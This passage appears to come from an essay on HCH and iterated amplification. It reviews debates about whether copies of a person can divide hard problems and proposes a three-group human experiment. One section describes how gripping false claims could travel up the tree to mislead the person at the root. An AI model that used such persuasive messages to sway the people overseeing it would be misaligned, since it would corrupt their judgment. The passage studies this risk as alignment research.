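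Wentworth objects that a group may have no way to notice a missing question. If the root asks her copies to list everything she should ask, neither she nor they can check the list without already knowing what belongs on it. Choosing experts has the same difficulty, because someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who is able to judge experts either.

Joe Collman, who defended HCH in that discussion, answered that the root needn't divide a hard question and could instead pass it on unchanged to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticize each other's work. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on such checks, he said, because it isn't meant to be efficient. Wentworth replied that the written question may already differ from what the root has in mind. He said that programmers in software companies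 can solve the wrong problem even after a manager has explained the whole problem in reasonable detail.

That is a good reason to let helpers ask what a question means, which strong HCH allows and a default sub-call doesn't. Asking doesn't help when the root hasn't noticed that her question is ambiguous.

### Copies of one person and ordinary organizations

Wentworth thinks we already know how well people split up intellectual work, because companies do it every day. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies mean well but still struggle, because it's hard to cleanly divide a problem that nobody has divided before. Assembly lines show that some problems can be divided. For HCH to be the main way of making AI safe, nearly every problem that comes up along the way would have to be divisible, and a single exception could spoil the result.

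Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has had similar experiences in engineering. He says ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until much of their knowledge overlaps. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser won't see that. He expects the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

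Wei Dai was himself skeptical of HCH, but he doubted that evidence from companies applies to it. He argued that employees have different interests and cost a lot, while Hugh's copies share the same values and HCH has as many of them as it needs. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where nearly everyone seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

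Shah added that copies can work out a detailed procedure once and then all follow it, while a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by Shah's argument that a group of 2¹⁰⁰ copies could use strategies that no real organization has tried, because as far as he could see, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

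Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard problem, he expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 1,500 players with ten minutes each. He later said he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per player. So someone can expect ten-minute relays to fail and still be hopeful about HCH. But then the relay results are only weak evidence for or against HCH, and that hope rests mostly on arguments about groups that nobody has observed.

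### Persuasive messages on their way up

A large tree may also favor the wrong answers. Wentworth imagines someone far down the tree ignoring the question and writing that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. This can happen without anyone intending harm. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people found hardest to leave out.

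Even the modest tree for the bridge and the dam has to leave out most of what the leaves write, since the root reads only one word for every 280 of theirs. Suppose one leaf in a thousand adds an alarming false claim, or about four in the whole tree, and each worker passes on such a claim nine times out of ten. A claim goes through two workers before it reaches the root, so each has an 81% chance of getting there, and the chance that at least one of the four does is over 99%. Any that arrive take up some of the few words the root reads, which leaves less room for details that are true but dull.

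This resembles the attacks that Christiano hoped to prevent by keeping questions simple, except that the tree finds the dangerous argument by accident. One commenter suggested giving the people a laboratory, so that they could weed out false claims by experiment. Wentworth agreed that this would make him a lot more optimistic. He also thought that copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he wasn't confident. He noted that most people probably believe the same about copies of themselves.

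The experiments with models hardly test the risk of persuasion, because many of them needed only short labels from the sub-calls. The risk grows with longer answers, which a tree has to use when a label would leave out too much of what the asker needs.

### Is the fault in models, people or reasoning?

Wei Dai has asked what the recent history of AI development implies for iterated amplification. In this method, from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a model learns to match a team of its own copies. AI companies have instead relied mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training reinforces successful attempts. Wei Dai suspects that language models don't reason well enough for iterated amplification to improve them without limit. He asks whether such a limit would come from the models, from human reasoning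 or from reasoning itself.

According to one reply, the models were partly to blame, but reasoning also can't make up for missing evidence. However long a group thinks about next month's weather, small errors in today's measurements will ruin the forecast. This limits HCH, but it applies equally to one person who thinks for a thousand years, so it's no reason to expect an HCH tree to do worse than that person.

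The same reply noted that reinforcement learning is somewhat like amplification, because a model works out an answer slowly and then learns to reach it faster. Another commenter added that this works only if the model already has some sense of which lines of thought are promising. Models can get that sense from the huge number of worked examples in mathematics and programming, but it may not take them far beyond what people can do.

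Companies' choice of reinforcement learning is weak evidence about what amplification could achieve. If a program can check answers with little computation, companies have enough reason to use reinforcement learning even if amplification would also work. The two methods can also be combined. Training with rewards made the small RLM of Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab better at splitting lists, so its earlier weakness was at least partly due to a lack of training.

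The same could be true of people, since most of Ought's relay players worked on only a few problems. Practice at splitting questions seems less likely to be enough for concepts that take months to learn. The theorems about perfect nodes give no reason to think reasoning itself is the obstacle, but they don't show how anyone would find the right program.

### A fair test with people

A fair test would give the same problems to three groups. In the first, each problem goes to a single person with as much time as she needs. In the second, it goes to a tree of people with 15 minutes each. In the third, it goes to as many people as are in the tree, who each work alone for 15 minutes, and it counts as solved if any of them solves it. Without the third group, a tree could get credit for the work of one brilliant member, as in the relays Wentworth heard about. Ideally a program would check the answers,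 as on Project Euler, so that nobody has to spend time picking out the right one.

Someone who doesn't know how well the problems split should choose them. Some problems should have obvious parts, like the search for a house, and others should require a concept the participants don't have, like a problem halfway through a textbook on an unfamiliar subject. For half the problems in each set, an expert who has read everything could write the sub-questions. If the tree succeeds only with the expert's questions, the problem can be divided, but people with little time can't work out how to divide it. The participants should practise together first, and the researchers should fix the scoring before seeing any results.

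Such a test would be feasible. Detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60% takes about 95 problems. If each problem takes one person 90 minutes and the tree gets five times as long, the tree needs 30 people per problem. The three groups together would need about 1,570 hours. At one point, Ought had more than 60 participants working a total of over 150 hours a week, so the test would have taken them between ten and eleven weeks.

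If the tree did better on the unfamiliar textbook than the people working alone, that would be strong evidence for HCH. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, because HCH allows far more helpers than any experiment can hire, and some strategies might work only with that many.

The researchers could separate the two kinds of limit by varying them independently. Some participants would get 15 minutes and a single page, others 15 minutes and the whole book, and others a whole day and a single page. The researchers could make the same comparison with models by limiting how many tokens each sub-call may write but letting it read many, and then doing the reverse. A model that can read 100,000 tokens but write only 2,000 would resemble a person with little time much more closely than the nodes in most of the RLM experiments do.
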